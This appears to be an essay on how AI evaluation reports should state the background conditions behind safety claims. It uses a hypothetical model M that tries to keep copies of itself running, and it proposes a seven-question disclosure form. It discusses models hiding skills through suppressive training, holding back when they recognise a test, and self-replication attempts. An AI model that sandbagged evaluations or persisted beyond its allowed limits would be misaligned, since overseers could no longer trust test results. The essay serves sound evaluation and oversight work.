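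The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in AI 800-3 that common ways of reporting benchmark results may "rely on implicit assumptions", and proposes a statistical model that makes them explicit. The 14% limit on M's success rate, for example, assumes that the 20 attempts were independent. A formula can state that assumption, but someone still has to check the network logs to find out whether M's copies were in contact.

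NIST's guidance on running these tests was still a draft in early 2026, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's practices are voluntary, and the last of their three stages is analysing and reporting results. In July, a best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, did not cover how to interpret results. It also excluded tests of agents on long tasks, the kind M took, but noted that many of its practices apply to them too.

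### What published reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM criteria. For most tests, two of the researchers judged independently, and all three then discussed any disagreements. They also sent their conclusions to the companies for comment.

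None of the three companies said concretely what would have falsified its conclusions. None gave full details of elicitation either, meaning the prompts, tools and other methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model. All three reports came out before the STREAM standard, so the companies couldn't have followed it. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were unusually detailed for the time, so many others probably left out more.

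The format of a test can affect whether it shows a difference between two models. OpenAI gave o3 and its earlier model o1 a multiple-choice test about solving problems in virology laboratories, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer instead of just one. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so o3 had apparently improved in a way the easier version didn't show. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but a reader also needed to know that another version might show a gap between the models.

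More recent documents state some conditions more clearly. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said it was relying on unverified assurances from OpenAI about training. Apollo Research said that because GPT-6 Astra was aware of being tested, its low rates of misbehavior showed little about its alignment. By contrast, the instructions in Anthropic's cyber tests included the unchecked statement that Claude had no internet access.

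### How much a report should say

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that people who justify a safety claim with a safety case are claiming to know, not just believe, that the system is acceptably safe. This knowledge is fallible, since the claim could be false even if the evidence is good. They think infallible knowledge about the safety of AI systems is unattainable because the systems' behavior is uncertain, they work in many settings, and their inner workings are hard to interpret.

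If Kaas and Habli are right, a developer need not be embarrassed about relying on conditions that might be false. But they also require that the evidence come from a process that reliably leads people to true beliefs, and testing a model that hides its skills isn't a reliable way to find out what it can do. A serious doubt about whether the model is hiding a skill is therefore also a doubt about whether the developer knows that the model lacks it.

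Kaas and Habli use the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how cooperative speakers behave in conversation to decide how much to tell people. Such speakers give as much information as the conversation's purpose requires and no more. They don't say things they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. They stay relevant and speak clearly, briefly and in a sensible order.

Kaas and Habli apply this to a system that predicts when intensive care patients can come off a ventilator. In an imagined conversation, a regulator worries that the system's predictions may be biased because its inputs include patients' ethnicity, gender and age. The developer answers that these inputs barely affect the predictions. The regulator asks whether a version without them performs differently. The developer admits that it hasn't trained one, but says it has reason to believe that leaving these inputs out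 wouldn't reduce the risk of bias. This is a good model for reporting an untested condition, because the regulator learns that nobody has run the test and why the developer thinks the result wouldn't matter much.

Under Grice's rule about evidence, what a report can state also depends on who writes it. M's developer may know that it didn't train M to hide the skill. An outside evaluator usually doesn't know this, so she should write "the developer told us that it did not train M to hide the skill". A report can also mislead by omission. If it gives M's budget, the rents and the version of the harness but doesn't mention hidden training, readers may assume that its authors had no serious doubt about it.

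Grice's rules are less useful to a regulator who doubts that the developer is cooperating. Kaas and Habli assume the safety claim is true, and they judge a conversation partly by how efficiently it persuades the listener. They also treat deliberate harm as a matter of security, though they say safety and security must be considered together. The regulator doesn't yet know whether the claim about M is true, and the developer may have deceived her. She needs to know who checked each condition and whether the check could have revealed a lie.

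### Seven questions about each condition

None of the rules and standards above provides a single form for this information. The following list is a new synthesis of the four positions on conditional claims, and no regulator requires it. For each background condition, the authors of a report would answer these questions:

1. What is the condition, in words?
2. Is it definite or open-ended?
3. Who controls it?
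4. How did people check it, and how likely was the check to reveal a problem?
5. What observation would show that it is false?
6. What follows for the claim if it is false?
7. When must someone check it again?

With the first two answers, readers know what they could test. Earman and colleagues think only a definite condition gives a claim testable consequences, so they would want a report to state when a condition is open-ended. Lange would accept an open-ended condition if people could apply it to new cases. A report can help by including one example that violates the condition and a similar example that doesn't. Suppose the condition is that nothing about the test led M to hold back. Recognising the simulation from its unusually round prices could violate it, but running out of computing budget would not, because a lack of resources is different from a lack of effort.

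Safety engineers ask who controls a condition because someone has to take responsibility for it. The answer also shows who might be able to check it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often build products on models that other companies maintain and can change without notice. A firm that builds a product on M can't be sure it will keep getting the version the testers used. If the report states that the developer controls the version, the firm knows whom to ask for a promise of advance warning of changes.

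The fourth question also comes from engineering. A report that says "We searched the training records and found nothing" should also state how often such a search would find hidden training, or "unknown" if nobody has measured this. If the evaluators varied the condition, the report should also give the range, as Woodward and Hitchcock's account suggests.

Pietroski and Rey's position supports the fifth question, but only if the observation is independent of the result the condition is meant to explain away. For outside help, a payment record would qualify, but M's success alone would not. If evaluators can't name such an observation, they should say that the condition is untestable for them and whether someone with more access could test it.

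The sixth question is necessary because some conditions matter much more than others. If somebody helps M after its release, the claim simply doesn't cover that case, but if the condition about hidden training is false, the regulator loses all the evidence for the claim.

Hempel's provisos concern particular applications of a theory, so evidence that nothing interfered with one version of M in June doesn't show that nothing interfered with another version in September. Engineers deal with this by setting expiry dates and listing events that require a new check. The EU code similarly requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

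### Excuses that nobody listed beforehand

The form needs a rule for what happens when M does something that the report said it couldn't do:

If the developer blames a result on a factor that the report did not list beforehand, the result counts as a failure of the claim until independent evidence supports that explanation.

In another version of the earlier example, the copy of M is still running in the real market on day 31, although its $500 should have run out after 25 days at $20 a day. This time, the developer says that a fault in the rental company's billing system stopped the charges on day 24. The report listed payments, accounts and contact with people, but not billing faults. Under the rule, the claim has failed for now, and nobody should rely on it when deciding about M.

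The developer then learns from the rental company's fault log that the company stopped charging 300 customers on day 24, most of whom had nothing to do with M. This is independent evidence, because the fault also explains the other customers' bills. The fault also made a difference to M, which had only $20 left and had earned nothing. The developer can now restore the claim with the added condition that the billing system works. But if such faults happen every month, the regulator may decide that the new claim is too narrow to be of much use.

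A factor on the list doesn't automatically excuse a success either. If the report says that the claim doesn't cover M with outside payments, the developer still has to show that somebody paid. Listing the factor settles in advance what falls outside the claim, so people don't have to argue about that after they know the result. For this to work, the developer should give the list to a third party before the tests. McCaslin and colleagues allow authors to change a registered interpretation when new factors come to light, if they acknowledge the change, and authors could treat new conditions the same way.

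The rule will sometimes suspend a true claim, as it would have suspended Newton's theory until someone found Neptune. Astronomers could safely wait for an explanation, but people may be using M in the meantime, so it seems better to suspend a true claim for a few weeks than to keep relying on a false one.

### The form filled in for M

Suppose the developer wants to make this claim:

> Even when M tries and has the support listed in this report, it keeps a copy of itself running for 30 days in fewer than 14% of attempts.

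The evidence is the 20 failures in the simulated market. The table shows possible answers to the seven questions for three of the conditions, with invented results for the checks.

| Question | Hidden training | Outside help | Effort in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | No training suppressed the skill without removing it | Nothing reached M except the listed support | Nothing about the test led M to hold back |
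| Definite or open-ended? | Definite | Definite, because the list sets a boundary | Open-ended; recognising the simulation could violate it, but running out of computing budget would not |
| Who controls it? | The developer | The testers | Nobody fully; the testers control how realistic the test is |
| How checked, and how well? | An outside auditor searched a sample of training records and found nothing. In trials, the search caught 60% of models with hidden skills and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones | The testers searched the network and payment logs. They noticed nine of ten planted leaks and found no others | The testers ran 20 more attempts while suppressing M's awareness of tests, and all failed. Nobody knows how often this would reveal a model that was holding back |
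| What would show it false? | Records of rewards for failing, or an earlier internal test in which M succeeded | A payment, message or login that isn't on the list | Successes when the testers suppress M's awareness |
| What follows if it is false? | The 20 failures no longer support the claim, and the developer withdraws it | The testers drop the affected attempts; without five of the 20, the limit rises from 14% to 18% | The failures show only how M behaves in tests like this one |
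| When to check again? | After any further training | Before each new round of tests | With each new version of M, or when a better check becomes available |

A complete report would include other conditions, such as whether the simulated market resembles the real one. But the regulator can already see from these three answers where to ask for more work. The testers have a good check for outside help. Their check for hidden training is mediocre, but she knows how reliable it is. The biggest gap is in the last column, because a clean result from a check of unknown quality could be strong evidence or almost none. The testers could try the same check on models trained to hold back when they recognise a test, though M might hold back in a different way.

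### What disclosure costs

If evaluators fill in the form for every condition they can think of, nobody may read the report carefully. The false assumption behind the loss of the first Ariane 5 was hard to find partly because there was so much documentation. Evaluators should follow Grice's advice to say no more than necessary, but they shouldn't just delete minor conditions, because small risks add up. If a claim depends on 40 independent conditions and each has a 1% chance of being false, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is false.

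A better solution is to put the full list in an appendix and begin the report with the condition that matters most. For M, the authors could write:

> M failed all 20 attempts. Our main doubt is whether it was trying, because we don't know how well our check for this works.

A developer might prefer to lead with a doubt it has already dealt with, so an outside reviewer should choose which condition comes first, or at least be free to publish a different choice. STREAM already requires authors to report notable disagreements about what the results mean, and a disagreement over the main doubt could be reported there too.

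Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Under the EU code, they give the Commission's AI Office a report with no redactions except those required by national security law. They have to publish only a summary, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. This compromise is reasonable for details such as training data or the exact design of a harness, but less so for the condition itself, since "no training suppressed the skill without removing it" reveals nothing that a competitor could use. A company could publish the condition, who checked it and the result, and show the method only to the regulator.

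Other details could help people misuse a model. If a public report stated that M almost never succeeds alone but often does with a verified account and one hour of human help a day, a criminal would know what to provide. Explaining exactly how an auditor searches for hidden training would also help a dishonest developer evade the search. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that party in the public report. Most readers would then have to trust the third party, but they would no longer be relying on the developer's word alone.

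The form also takes time to fill in, and safety teams often work under pressure to release a model. A shared format would reduce the work if several regulators accepted it. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes one for the reports that developers must write about using models inside their own companies, designed to suit three sets of rules, including the EU code. Internal use still needs separate answers to the seven questions, because M might have help from engineers, other models and company accounts. A claim that excludes such help would be little evidence of the risk inside the company.

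The hardest problem is that a developer may be the only source for a condition about its own intentions. The form would then name the developer as both the party that controls the condition and the party that checked it, which should make a reader suspicious. Such an entry should use the words "the developer states", never "confirmed".

Outside evaluators can help if they don't depend on the developer's approval. SecureBio has published reports, separate from the developers' own, on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5. The EU code requires independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and doesn't count anyone who depends on the company financially as independent. But an independent evaluator may still see only what the developer shows her, so her report should also list any records she asked for and didn't get.
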